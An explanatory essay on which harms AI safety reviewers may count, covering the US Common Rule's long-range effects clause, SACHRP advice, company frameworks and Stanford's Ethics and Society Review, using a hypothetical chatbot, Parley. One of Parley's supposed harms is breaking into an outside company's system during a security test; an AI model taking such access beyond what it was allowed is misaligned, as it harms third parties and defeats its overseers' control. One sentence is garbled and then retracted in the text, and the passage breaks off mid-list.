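# Which harms a safety reviewer may count when assessing an AI system

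## What it means for a harm to be inside or outside a review

A safety reviewer examines the harm an AI system might do, then approves the system, restricts it or reports on it. Every reviewer works under a mandate, which may be a regulation, a company policy or a contract, that limits which harms may influence the verdict. The scope of the review is the set of harms the reviewer may or must weigh. A harm outside the scope can be large, likely and widely known and still not affect the verdict.

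### Reviewers and their mandates

In the United States, an ethics board called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve covered research on human subjects before it starts. The Common Rule, codified in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), lets the board approve a study, require changes or reject it. The board has authority only over research on human subjects, meaning (roughly) living people whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using their identifiable private information. So a university team that recruits volunteers to confide in a chatbot may need a board's approval, but a company can release the same chatbot to ten million customers without that approval if it isn't planning a study.

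AI companies have set up their own committees. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group examines test results and safeguards for the most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group focuses on severe harm and can only make recommendations. Senior management makes the decisions, which a board committee oversees.

Regulators take their mandates from statutes. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions the European Commission publishes as *Article 3*, gives supervisory roles to national market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office. Duties under the Act vary with the product. *Risk levels*, from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among the applications that face minimal rules or none, so a shop that adds one to its help page has little to assess. The developer of the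 underlying model may have much more to do, because the Act also covers "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

Outside auditors are the newest kind of reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines their job as verifying developers' safety and security claims, and judging the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards, with secure access to non-public information. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor who checks a company only against its own policy will leave out whatever that policy omits. Brundage and colleagues would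 also have auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice.

A reviewer's mandate can change while the technology stays the same. The US standards agency NIST publishes the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the guide's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and a revision is in progress. Misinformation does the same damage whether or not the guide mentions it, but a reviewer using the revised guide will have one less prompt to look for it.

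### Harm and risk

A harm is damage to a person, a group or something people value. HHS's *Belmont Report*, the 1979 statement of principles behind US research ethics, lists psychological, physical, legal, social and economic harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's guide, lists individuals, communities, society, the environment and the planet as possible victims.

Risk is harder to define. The Belmont commission used the word for the possibility that harm may occur, and noted that "small" or "high" risk usually refers, often ambiguously, to both the likelihood of a harm and its severity. The AI Act and NIST define risk as a combination of the two, but neither gives a formula. If a reviewer multiplied probability by the number of deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths would weigh the same as one certain death. A committee that looks only for catastrophes would still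 consider only the first.

A review's scope is set before reviewers estimate any risks. They estimate the risk only of harms inside the scope, so a harm outside it gets no estimate. "The review found no serious risk" can therefore mean either that the reviewers assessed a harm and found little risk, or that the harm was out of scope and they didn't assess it.

### One chatbot and six harms

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose chatbot called Parley. The company tests it, releases it to the public and improves it every few months, and a university team studies it with volunteers. Six things go wrong:

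- Parley encourages a distressed user to self-harm.
- A user has Parley write the messages that defraud a stranger.
- Parley helps someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
- Over several years, Parley slowly shifts the opinions of millions of users.
- Families and schools turn to Parley and stop hiring tutors.
- During a security test before release, Parley breaks into an outside company's system.

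Hardly anyone would deny that these are harms, though the shift in opinion is perhaps arguable, depending on how it comes about. Reviewers disagree about which of these harms they should count, and they use six tests to decide, often without saying so.

### The six tests

Causal proximity is how directly a harm follows from the thing under review, rather than from later events and other people's choices. When Parley breaks into a company's system, the software itself does the damage. The tutors lose work only after thousands of parents and headteachers make their own decisions. Their loss is a downstream harm, meaning one that arises only after someone else applies, adapts or reacts to the system. Rules differ on how indirect a harm may be. Under the AI Act, a malfunction is a "serious incident" if it leads "directly or indirectly" to outcomes such as a death. A harm passes OpenAI's test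 if someone can identify a plausible causal pathway to it. Reviewers also apply the proximity test unevenly. The biological weapon depends on another person's choice just as the tutors' loss does, so a reviewer who applied the test strictly would have to exclude both.

Whether a harm falls inside a review can also depend on who suffers it. A third party is anyone affected by a system or study who is neither its user nor its research subject, such as the defrauded stranger, the tutor, or the company with the intruder in its network. The Belmont commission accepted that research can affect subjects, their families and society at large, but expected effects on the immediate subject to carry special weight. The Common Rule gives subjects much greater weight. To approve a study, the board compares risks *to subjects* with the expected benefits, and the approval test never mentions bystanders.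 The reporting rule does cover unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", so a harm to a bystander can enter the file once something has gone wrong. NIST, by contrast, notes that the people an AI system may harm are not always its direct users.

The time horizon covers both how long a harm takes to begin and how slowly it builds. A weapon might take a year to prepare and then kill within days. A drift in opinion can begin on the day of release and go unnoticed for years because each conversation contributes so little. Rules that cover only the near term tend to exclude both delayed and slow harms. The Common Rule excludes the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from IRB review, and OpenAI tracks only harms that people would feel at once or could not remedy.

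Severity thresholds set a minimum size of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, and these minimums vary widely. For an IRB, "minimal risk" means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life, so even a distressing questionnaire can matter. Under the AI Act, one death is enough for a serious incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how it meets Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The "single incident" condition matters as much as the numbers, because a cumulative harm such as Parley's effect on opinion consists of many small effects, none of which would count alone, and may never produce an incident to measure.

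Reviewers may also ask whether a harm is new. People committed fraud, built weapons and swayed voters before chatbots, and a developer can fairly object to being blamed for what a search engine already allowed. Whether a harm counts as new depends on what the AI system is compared with. OpenAI asks whether existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could produce the same outcome at the same scale, for the same cost and by the same people. Under this test, swindling one stranger is clearly not new, but swindling a hundred thousand strangers in their own languages for the price of a subscription might be. The comparison date should also stay fixed, because if reviewers compared each version of Parley only with the previous year's, every release could look like a small step even if the total change were large.

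Finally, whether a harm is inside a review can depend on whether anyone can measure it in time. OpenAI will put a capability in its most closely watched group only if there is a test that closely tracks the potential for the harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. NIST holds that failure to measure a risk implies neither a high risk nor a low one. That seems logically right, but a committee with a release date still has to decide how to treat the harms it cannot measure, and leaving them out has the same practical effect as scoring them zero.

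Parley's six harms come out as follows. The entries are rough, and a reviewer could contest several.

| Harm | Causal proximity | Who suffers | Time horizon | Severity | New? | Measurable before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Close, though the user acts | User | Hours to months | Up to one death per case | Partly | Partly; long conversations are hard to imitate |
| Fraud | One user's choice away | Third party | Days to weeks | Money, one victim at a time | In scale and cost | Willingness to help, yes; total losses, no |
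| Biological weapon | Several steps and a malicious person away | Third parties | Long preparation, sudden effect | Possibly thousands of deaths or more | Yes, if the help exceeds older tools | Yes, through tests of knowledge and skill |
| Shifted opinions | Diffuse | Users and the society they vote in | Years | Tiny per person, perhaps large in sum | In reach and personal tailoring | Barely |
| Displaced tutors | Distant; others decide | Third parties | Years | Lost income across an occupation | As automation, no; for tutors, largely | No |
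| Break-in during testing | Immediate | Third party | Immediate | From trivial to serious | Partly | Only as it happens, in the test logs |

Only the biological weapon does well on most of the tests, though it does poorly on causal proximity. The break-in is direct, quick and easy to document, but a review of what will happen *after* release can miss it because the testing itself causes the damage.

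### Blocked, disclosed, referred or ignored

Admitting a harm to a review settles less than it seems to, because reviewers can do several things with it.

The strongest way to count a harm is to let it block approval. An institutional review board (IRB) can refuse a study, and university officials may not overrule that refusal, though they may turn down research the board has approved. The company equivalent is a release gate, a rule that lets a finding delay or stop a model's development or deployment. The standard case is Parley's help with a biological weapon.

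A reviewer can instead require disclosure. Volunteers in the university's study must receive a description of any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts to them, so if Parley might worsen a volunteer's distress, that risk belongs on the consent form. NIST wants providers to document residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, so that users know about it. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, known risks and safeguards. Disclosure works best for people who read the warning and can choose not to join the study or use the system. A consent form does not reach the stranger who gets the fraudulent message, and even a well-written system card does little for a tutor.

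Reviewers can also refer a harm to another body or process. OpenAI plans to consult the US government about nuclear risks because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and it handles persuasion through product rules and monitoring instead of its Preparedness Framework. Other referrals are much vaguer. The Belmont commission made investigators and their institutions responsible for anticipating the risks of particular projects, but left the longer-term risks of research in general to "members of the larger society", who are not an organized body.

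The remaining possibility is that everyone ignores the harm. This can be hard to distinguish from referral from the outside, because a reviewer who writes that a problem is "for society" or "for policymakers" may have passed it on or dropped it. Finding out requires asking which body received the problem, whether that body has any power over it, and whether it acted.

One harm can get several of these treatments at once, and a harm inside the scope does not always get the strongest one. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI counts harmful manipulation, including campaigns to sway public opinion, as a systemic risk. But it calls its approach "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to address many of these risks better than testing before release. A slow shift in opinion caused by Parley itself, with no campaign behind it, would be even harder to catch before launch.

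### Reasons for a narrow scope and for a wide one

The first argument for narrow scope is that reviewers may lack the competence to judge broader harms. An IRB needs at least five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution, and it may invite specialists, who get no vote. Such a board can judge whether an interview will upset a volunteer, but its makeup does not equip it to forecast the market for tutors. A related worry is that reviewers' forecasts diverge more the further they look, so a developer or researcher may not be able to predict what will get a proposal rejected.

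Workload also affects which harms a review covers. NIST warns that trying to eliminate every risk can waste scarce resources, and OpenAI says it sets a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention that matches their size. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise designed its safety framework to address risks in proportion to their severity.

The fear of censorship is, to my mind's nearest neutral equivalent, the weightiest of these concerns for research.

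*Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. The section continues from here.*

For research, the most serious concern may be censorship. Suppose the university team finds that children learn more from Parley than from human tutors. A board that counted lost tutoring jobs as a harm of the study would have grounds to stop a true and useful result from appearing. If it counted effects on public opinion, it could refuse any study whose findings might help a side it opposes.

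All these arguments concern one reviewer at a time, but the case for wide scope starts from what happens when every reviewer accepts them. The ethics board, the company committee and the regulator may each have a good reason to leave out the same harm, and then no one examines it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part, such as a model in isolation, and draws a conclusion about the whole. They also point out that harm can arise even when a model never reaches an external product. On that reasoning, a review would cover Parley's break-in.

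The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior that harms users or third parties, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. These categories include the fraud, the weapon, the break-in and the distressed user, and if read broadly, they could also cover the shift in opinion. The tutors' lost work doesn't fit easily into any of the four, even though the proposal's stated aim is comprehensive coverage.

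## The US research rule that bars review boards from weighing long-range effects

The Common Rule explicitly excludes one class of harm from review by US ethics boards. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks "that fall within the purview of its responsibility". The rule gives one example, "the possible effects of the research on public policy". With other safety reviews, outsiders usually have to infer the limits from what the reviewers leave out.

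The long-range effects clause is part of the approval test, in which a review board weighs the risks to subjects against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge that may result. The clause limits which effects the board may count as risks.

The term "long-range" is slightly misleading, because the clause concerns how a harm comes about more than when. If an experimental drug gives a volunteer cancer twenty years later, that was a risk for the board to weigh, because the drug itself caused the harm. If a legislature reads the trial's results and cuts funding for an older treatment the next month, the harm to patients comes from how the knowledge was applied, and the board was right to ignore it.

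### From the 1978 report to the 1981 regulation

The clause comes from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, the temporary body that also wrote the Belmont Report. In its 1978 report on review boards, the commission wanted boards to count only the risks and benefits that might come from conducting the research. It said they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on "public policy affecting a segment of the population".

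The commission also said that such consequences "may be relevant to a policy decision by an institution" on whether to approve the research there, and that the board could advise the institution in those cases. So a board that expected a study's findings to cause harm could not reject the study for that reason, but it could raise the concern with the university's leaders, who could refuse to host the work.

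HHS (1981) kept the exclusion in its final rule and dropped the referral. The department had received more than 500 public comments on the commission's report and its own draft, and over a third of the commenters wrote about the criteria for approving research. Only a few mentioned long-range effects. Some of those found the exclusion unclear and wanted HHS to delete it, while others agreed with it. HHS replied that it had clarified the risk-benefit test and repeated, without defending the rule, that boards should look at the conduct of the research, not its long-range effects on public policy. HHS left the referral out even when it summarized the commission's recommendations, and gave no reason for the omission in its discussion of the approval criteria.

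The commission had told board members where to send concerns about long-range effects, but the regulation did not. The omission had little legal effect, since university officials could still turn down a study that the board had approved, and the clause does not stop a board member from writing to the dean. HHS also withdrew a proposed requirement that boards judge whether a study's scientific methods were appropriate, but in that case it named peer review as a substitute. It named no substitute for reviewing long-range effects, so a university that wanted them examined had to create its own arrangement, as Stanford later did with its Ethics and Society Review.

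The commission did not argue at length for excluding long-range effects; its report presents the exclusion as part of counting only what the research itself does. Social scientists' distrust of review boards at the time may explain more. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009), a history based partly on government archives, describes years of protest by social scientists who expected local boards to be incompetent or biased. In 1966 one scholarly society feared that board members would be too sensitive to "political and personal considerations". In 1975 the board at MIT told a researcher that he could not interview Boston antibusing activists who were breaking the law, because someone might use the interviews against them.

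The MIT board stopped a study of an ongoing political dispute while acting well within its scope, to protect research subjects, so the fear of censorship had some basis. But Schrag's history is mostly about which studies boards should review, so it is background to the clause rather than proof of anyone's motive.

### Did the Medicaid copayment disputes shape the clause?

Another possible origin is a legal dispute over Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In the 1970s officials experimented with making some recipients pay part of their care costs. Opponents challenged cost-cutting experiments in court in California, New York and Georgia. According to *Health Care Cost Containment Experiments*, an analysis of the three cases, the California and New York courts let the experiments continue, but the Georgia court held that the human-subjects regulations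 applied and a review board had to examine the experiment first. The order in the Georgia case, *Crane v. Mathews* (Moye, 1976), is dated June 14, 1976.

Ten days later the lead defendant, David Mathews, Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HHS's predecessor), signed a notice interpreting his own regulations. *Secretary's Interpretation of “Subject at Risk”* (1976) held that the regulations had never been intended to protect people from the effects of research "directed at social or economic changes". It listed a copayment toward government-financed medical care among the things that would not put anyone "at risk". Mathews reasoned that risk should be measured against the daily life of the average American, who already pays for medical care. This comparison left out the most likely harm, which is that a charge too small to trouble the average American can keep a poor patient from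 seeing a doctor.

The record does not show that the 1976 interpretation led to the clause, although both keep effects of social policy out of board review and the commission's report came only two years after the interpretation. Neither the commission's passage on long-range effects nor HHS's reply to the comments on it mentions copayments. HHS did connect the interpretation to a proposed exemption for certain large-scale studies. It abandoned that exemption in 1981 because it decided that boards should review studies of benefit programs even where asking every recipient for consent would be impossible.

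The two exclusions also cover different harms. A Medicaid patient who skips a doctor's visit because of an experimental charge is harmed by the experiment itself. The long-range effects clause would apply only to harm that comes later, when other states read the results and introduce their own charges.

HHS seems to have recognized that the clause would not be enough. In March 1982 it issued a *Waiver of Requirements as Applied to Medicaid Demonstration Projects Involving Cost-Sharing*, which exempted these experiments entirely from board review and did not cite the clause. The department argued that the only proper standard was the one in the Social Security Act, whether a project was "likely to assist in promoting the objectives" of Medicaid. The Secretary therefore took over the cases that the boards lost, but judged whether the experiment would help the program rather than whether the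 risk to recipients was reasonable, as a board would have done. HHS later exempted studies of public benefit programs more generally, reasoning that senior program officials already review them.

### Useful knowledge counts, harmful use does not

Under the approval test, a review board may count the possible benefits of applying a study's findings but not the possible harms. Suppose the university team studying Parley, the imaginary chatbot, recruits 400 volunteers to find out which conversational style best changes people's minds about vaccines. The volunteers risk some annoyance. The finding could help doctors talk to hesitant parents, but it could equally help someone who wants to frighten those parents. The board may count the help to doctors as part of the importance of the knowledge, but it may not count the potential misuse as a risk, because that is a long-range effect of applying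 the knowledge.

In symbols, let R be the risk to the volunteers, B the benefit to them, K the importance of the knowledge and H the harm that people later do with it. The board asks whether R is reasonable in relation to B and K together. H does not appear. (Nobody at HHS proposed an actual sum, and the commission accepted that harms and benefits might not be quantifiable. The letters only show what is on the scales.)

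There is a decent defense of excluding long-range harms. A review board decides whether researchers may ask particular people to take a risk, often for the sake of others, not whether the study is good for the world. Harm to strangers in ten years is not a burden on those volunteers. The defense is weaker when it comes to the importance of the knowledge, which is the reason for asking them. If the finding will do more damage than good, the volunteers have taken their risk for something not worth having, and that does seem to bear on whether anyone should have asked them.

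One could argue that the test already accounts for harmful knowledge, because such knowledge is less important. A sensible board would notice that propagandists could also use the vaccine study and would give less weight to the importance of its findings. The clause allows this, since it bars boards only from counting long-range effects as *risks* and does not mention importance.

The problem with this reply is that "importance" is ambiguous. A method for making a virus more contagious is important because of what people could do with it, and a board could rate it highly while dreading its use. A board that lowers its rating because of harmful applications is also counting effects that the clause excludes. HHS explained in 1981 that boards should consider the risks and benefits of conducting the research, not its long-range effects on policy. Taken strictly, that would exclude good applications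 too and leave boards almost nothing to count as importance, since most knowledge matters because people use it.

The most serious problem is that K, the importance of the knowledge, cannot fall below zero. If R, the risk to subjects, is 1, K is 10 and H, the long-range harm, is 1,000, then marking K down for the harm brings it to zero and leaves 990 units of harm uncounted. A board might still reject a study with no important result if it were dangerous to its subjects. But the commission wrote that where research presents no significant risk to subjects, a board should not block it for seeming to be of marginal scientific importance, so with R at 1 the study goes ahead. Marking K down therefore works for studies that endanger their volunteers, which boards already examine closely, but fails for studies that are harmless to take part in and whose findings are dangerous. A good deal of research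 with chatbots could be of the second sort, because talking to a machine for an hour rarely hurts anyone.

### People at risk who never joined the study

The commission had wanted researchers to tell volunteers about any additional costs "to subjects or third parties" from taking part, but in 1981 HHS required them to mention only costs to the subject. Apart from the reporting rule, the regulations extend beyond subjects only to the fetus, in research with pregnant women.

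Research has also hurt people who were not its subjects. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service watched the effects of syphilis on 399 African American men for forty years without offering them treatment. From 1975 the government paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

The health secretary's advisory committee on research protections, known as SACHRP, took up the problem in March 2022. Its paper, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), recommends that boards identify and try to reduce risks to living people who are exposed to a study without being its subjects. The advice is not binding, but the committee pointed out that no regulation forbids boards to consider such people and that many already do. It wanted boards to take particular responsibility for those who do not know they are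 exposed and cannot protect themselves, such as the sexual partner of someone testing an experimental barrier contraceptive.

SACHRP also worried about "mission creep", the tendency of boards to become responsible for everything with an ethical side. It therefore proposed that boards sort risks to non-subjects by four characteristics.

Probability is how likely the harm is, and magnitude is how extensive, severe or intense it would be. The committee set a threshold for magnitude, saying that boards should review a risk to non-subjects only if it exceeds the ordinary risks of daily life. This excludes trivial harms, such as a neighbor's annoyance at a researcher's parked car, but it also makes cumulative harm hard to count. If a study slightly misleads each of 50,000 people who are not its subjects, the harm to each may fall below the threshold, and the committee gave no instructions for adding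 these harms up. The threshold also raises the question, familiar from the Medicaid dispute, of whose daily life sets the standard.

A board can foresee a harm even if it is unlikely, such as a rare infection passing from a volunteer to a nurse. A harm that has never happened before, and that earlier studies gave no reason to expect, is unforeseeable even if it later turns out to be common. SACHRP would hold boards responsible only for what they could reasonably foresee. This is fair to board members, but new technology tends to produce harms without precedents, and this standard would not protect the first people to suffer them.

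### How direct is direct enough?

The fourth characteristic, causal proximity, matters most. SACHRP defined it as the degree to which a harm stems "directly and immediately from the research" rather than as a downstream, secondary or contingent consequence. It describes the link between the study and the harm, which is separate from likelihood, so even a very likely harm can be remote.

In one of SACHRP's examples, researchers expose a volunteer to an infectious agent, and the volunteer passes it to a relative at home, who becomes seriously ill. The board should consider that illness because it is closely connected to the research. If the relative's doctor then tries a drug outside its approved use and it causes a rare toxic reaction, the board need not consider the reaction, because it comes from the drug. In another example, an experimental operation means a long recovery for half of the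 patients. Their families will probably suffer in some way, perhaps by losing time at work, but how much depends on each family's circumstances. SACHRP put such effects outside the board's concern even when they are serious and common.

SACHRP applied the rule to a study of aggression in the younger brothers of adolescents with a record of juvenile offenses, which was meant to test whether a neurochemical measurement could predict violent behavior. The committee thought the study or its results could stigmatize the family of any adolescent with a record, and it treated that stigma as a direct effect that boards should count. Politicians might also respond to the results by increasing surveillance of such families or forcing the boys into prevention programs resembling boot camps. The committee called that speculative and contingent, and excluded it under the long-range effects clause.

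For the boys, this is an odd place to draw the line, because compulsory boot camp is surely worse than a neighbor's suspicion. Stigma is also less direct than it looks. Neighbors have to hear about the study and decide to think less of the family, much as legislators have to hear about it and decide to vote for a bill.

A better explanation may be that the rule separates harms a board can reduce from harms it cannot. SACHRP noted that careful study design and publication could reduce the stigma. A board can ask researchers to reword a recruitment letter or to avoid naming a neighborhood, but it cannot amend a bill. However, this reasoning would also let boards count some harms that the clause excludes. For example, a board could ask a team to leave the working details of a dangerous method out of its paper, which would reduce a harm that arises only when somebody applies the knowledge.

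SACHRP's own examples show that the test is hard to apply and that two careful boards could use this guidance and disagree about the same harm. In discussing a study of a cluster of adolescent suicides, SACHRP counted the stigma that publication might bring on the families but called a refusal of life insurance to those families causally remote. Yet for a study of a gene for early dementia, its table of harms that boards should try to identify lists the risk that life insurers will discriminate against relatives. For a study that used credit scores to predict academic and professional performance, the table also lists discrimination against low-income applicants for medical residencies, which would presumably happen only if the people choosing residents acted on the finding.

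The committee wanted boards to rely on existing specialists, such as radiation safety committees, biosafety committees and community advisory boards. These bodies deal with hazards from materials or with the concerns of a local community. None of them is responsible for assessing how a legislature or an insurer will use a research result.

### Research on existing data

All of this applies only to a study that comes before a board, and much AI research never does. Under the Common Rule, a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with them. A living person is also a human subject if a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates their identifiable private information or identifiable samples. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily work out, whose it is. A researcher who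 works with records stripped of names and other identifying details may have no human subjects, even if the records describe many people.

This definition also goes back to the commission's 1978 report. The 1974 regulations had applied to "subjects at risk", so whether a study needed review depended partly on the danger to a person. Under the commission's definition, it depended on how the researcher got the data. Schrag objects that this covered harmless conversations, because an interview is an interaction. For AI, the same definition can be too narrow, because it can leave out work with large effects on people the researchers never meet.

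HHS made a similar choice about existing data in 1981, when it exempted studies of records and specimens if these were publicly available or if researchers recorded the information without identifiers. Some commenters had worried about confidentiality, and HHS answered that other laws protected it well enough. That answer dealt with the people in the records, but a model that learns from the records can also affect people who aren't in them.

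Suppose a university team obtains a million old school records with the names removed and trains a model to predict which students will drop out. The team contacts nobody, so it has no human subjects and needs no approval. Colleges then use the model to turn applicants away. If the team had instead interviewed twenty students about their homework, it would at least have had to check whether it needed a board's approval.

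SACHRP acknowledged that published findings from non-identifiable data may harm groups and communities, and that such research can proceed without board review. It assigned the problem to the "individual and collective responsibility" of sponsors, institutions, investigators, journal editors and others. A sponsor can withhold money and an editor can reject a paper. But each party can easily leave a shared duty to the others, and an editor sees the work only after the team has built the model.

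In 2026, specialists in research review were still looking for a way to deal with the bar on weighing long-range effects. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue that AI shifts risk from individual subjects to the larger populations affected by AI-driven decisions. They propose a three-stage framework that matches the depth of review to how mature a system is and how close it is to affecting people. A model that researchers are only training on old data would get a lighter review than one that influences real decisions.

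Before development starts, the team would also have to state what the system does, for whom, in what setting and within what limits. In one of the paper's examples, a model identifies struggling undergraduates. Academic advisors may use its scores to offer help, but nobody may add the scores to official student records or use them for enrollment decisions or discipline.

With a statement like that, a board can examine a system's intended use without having to forecast policy. The statement would not affect the hypothetical dropout model, which had no human subjects and so no review. Even where a board approves a set of limits, its authority covers only the research, so a college that later buys the finished product could ignore them.

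There is little evidence so far that the framework improves decisions. Eto and colleagues count at least 21 institutions that have adopted or adapted it, and quote grateful reviewers who felt more confident. They criticize an earlier set of AI questions because the Department of Veterans Affairs' pilot measured reviewers' attitudes and did not show that the questions changed outcomes or protected participants better, but their own results have the same limitation.

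The clause's phrase "applying knowledge" is also hard to interpret for AI research. It suits a study that ends in a finding, but an AI study may end in a working model that anyone can download and run the same day. The wording leaves open whether the resulting damage is an effect of applying knowledge or of distributing a tool. SACHRP treats the publication of results as part of the research and counts its direct effects. By the same logic, a board could treat the release of a model as the researchers' own act and count the immediate harm. A board that read "knowledge" broadly would exclude that harm.

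### What a board could count in Parley's case

An ethics board has no authority over Parley as a commercial product, so the answers below apply to the university's study with volunteers. They assume the board follows both the regulation and SACHRP's advice.

The rule is easy to apply to self-harm because a distressed volunteer is a research subject and the conversation with the AI is part of the study. The board can require screening, warnings, an on-call counselor or a different study, or it can refuse approval.

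It is less clear whether a board may count fraud. If a volunteer uses the study's account to swindle a stranger, the victim is not a subject, and the harm depends on the volunteer's own decision. SACHRP does not treat every such decision as a reason to exclude the harm. For example, volunteers in HIV prevention trials may overestimate their protection, take more sexual risks and expose their partners to infection, and SACHRP lets boards consider those partners. A board could reason the same way about the stranger if the fraud was foreseeable and more than trivial, and could ask the team to block or monitor such requests. The board may not count the victims of a fraudster who learns a trick from the published paper after the study ends, because that harm comes from applying the knowledge the study produced.

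The same division applies to the risk of a biological weapon. Suppose the team tests whether Parley helps people with basic scientific training to plan an attack. A volunteer might leave the laboratory with dangerous instructions, which is improbable but foreseeable and potentially catastrophic. SACHRP offers no formula for weighing a very small probability against a very large harm, but the board could reasonably require the team to vet the volunteers or replace the dangerous steps with harmless ones. On a strict reading of the rule, the board may not consider what a reader of the published paper might do, although far more people will read the paper than take part in the study.

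As for opinions, the board can consider what happens to the volunteers. If Parley misleads them as part of the experiment, the members can ask whether the deception is itself harmful and whether the team will explain it afterward. They cannot count the effect on an election if a political party adopts the technique. They also cannot count any harm to the tutors, whom schools may drop because the study shows that children learn more from Parley. That could be the most predictable of the six harms, but it depends entirely on other people applying the result.

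The last case is the break-in, in which Parley enters an outside company's computers during a security test. By SACHRP's standard, few harms could be more direct. If the break-in happened during the study with volunteers, a board could count the risk to employees and customers whose private data Parley exposed. It could not count the company's own losses, because SACHRP includes only living individuals among non-subjects. In the original story, however, the developer runs the test on its own software before release. That test has no human subjects, so no board would consider causal proximity.

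## Stanford's second board for harms to society

A remark about a rejected grant application led to a board at Stanford University that reviews the harms IRBs must leave aside. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview with the founders, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalled an email from Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean. Satz had observed that IRBs look at risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. In 2020, Bernstein and Satz set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) with the political scientist Margaret Levi, the bioethicist David Magnus, and others.

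Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, and no law requires an ESR, so the founders needed a way to make researchers take part. *Biomedical Scientists' Perceptions of Ethical and Social Implications* describes an ethics consultation service that Stanford launched for biomedical scientists in 2005, but such a service mostly helps people who ask for it. The ESR's founders instead arranged with the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which funds AI research, to hold back each grant until the researchers had completed the review.

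### From statement to grant

Researchers send a short statement with their grant application. In the first part they describe the risks to the society they are studying, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second they give principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. Researchers are also asked what would happen if a company outside their control copied the work. The long-range effects clause keeps this kind of harm out of an IRB's decision. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

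Stanford HAI first judges proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, including one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The researchers see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must reply.

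The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. Researchers answer in written addenda, where they can commit to particular safeguards. When the panel is satisfied, it recommends the project and Stanford HAI releases the money. The panel can also recommend against funding, but Stanford HAI makes the final decision.

### One tutoring project before two boards

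In the ESR's first year, six professors from computer science, education and psychology applied for a large grant to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. Bernstein and colleagues published the ESR panel's questions, and the Common Rule makes it fairly clear what an IRB could ask about the same project.

The pupils who try the tutor would be research subjects. An IRB could ask how the team would get consent, who would see the pupils' records, whether the pupils were selected fairly and whether a bad tutor might set a child back. It could not count the risk that school districts would read the results and employ fewer teachers.

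The team had written that its tools would "force-multiply teachers". The ESR panel first asked what in the design would make the tutor more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. The researchers cited work that ranked teachers among the workers AI was least likely to displace, and they agreed to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

The panel had two other questions. It asked whether the training data would reflect pupils from different backgrounds, and what the software would learn to do if the team rewarded it for keeping learners engaged over the long term. Such a system might concentrate on the pupils who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer pupils, who drop out more often. The team put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of representation, promised to test the tutor with diverse groups and agreed to consult experts in educational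 equity. The panel then passed the proposal. (In practice the ESR usually comes first, because it must finish before the grant arrives, while the IRB must approve the study before data collection.)

The promise about teachers constrains the design, and an IRB would have had no grounds to ask for it. But it binds only this team, so a company that copied the tutor could leave the teacher out. The ESR's reach would be just as limited with Parley, the imaginary chatbot. If the university team studying Parley applied to Stanford HAI, the panel could ask about displaced tutors and the political use of persuasion research. Parley's developer doesn't need a Stanford grant, so the panel would never review its work.

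In other cases the panel settled for less. One team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work, and acknowledged that oppressive employers or governments could use it for surveillance. When the panel pressed for specific safeguards, the researchers described how they would protect their data but not what should happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel eventually accepted a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper from the project. Another team, building models to interpret remote sensing data, argued that authoritarian states could already build their own. The panel pointed out that this was an assumption, but did not require a reply.

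### What the first year's evaluation found

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. All six large projects and ten of the seed projects had to respond to the panel, and three of those ten went through more than one round. The ESR eventually supported all 41, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues then counted the seed proposals in which the researchers or the panel raised each kind of issue. The most common were:

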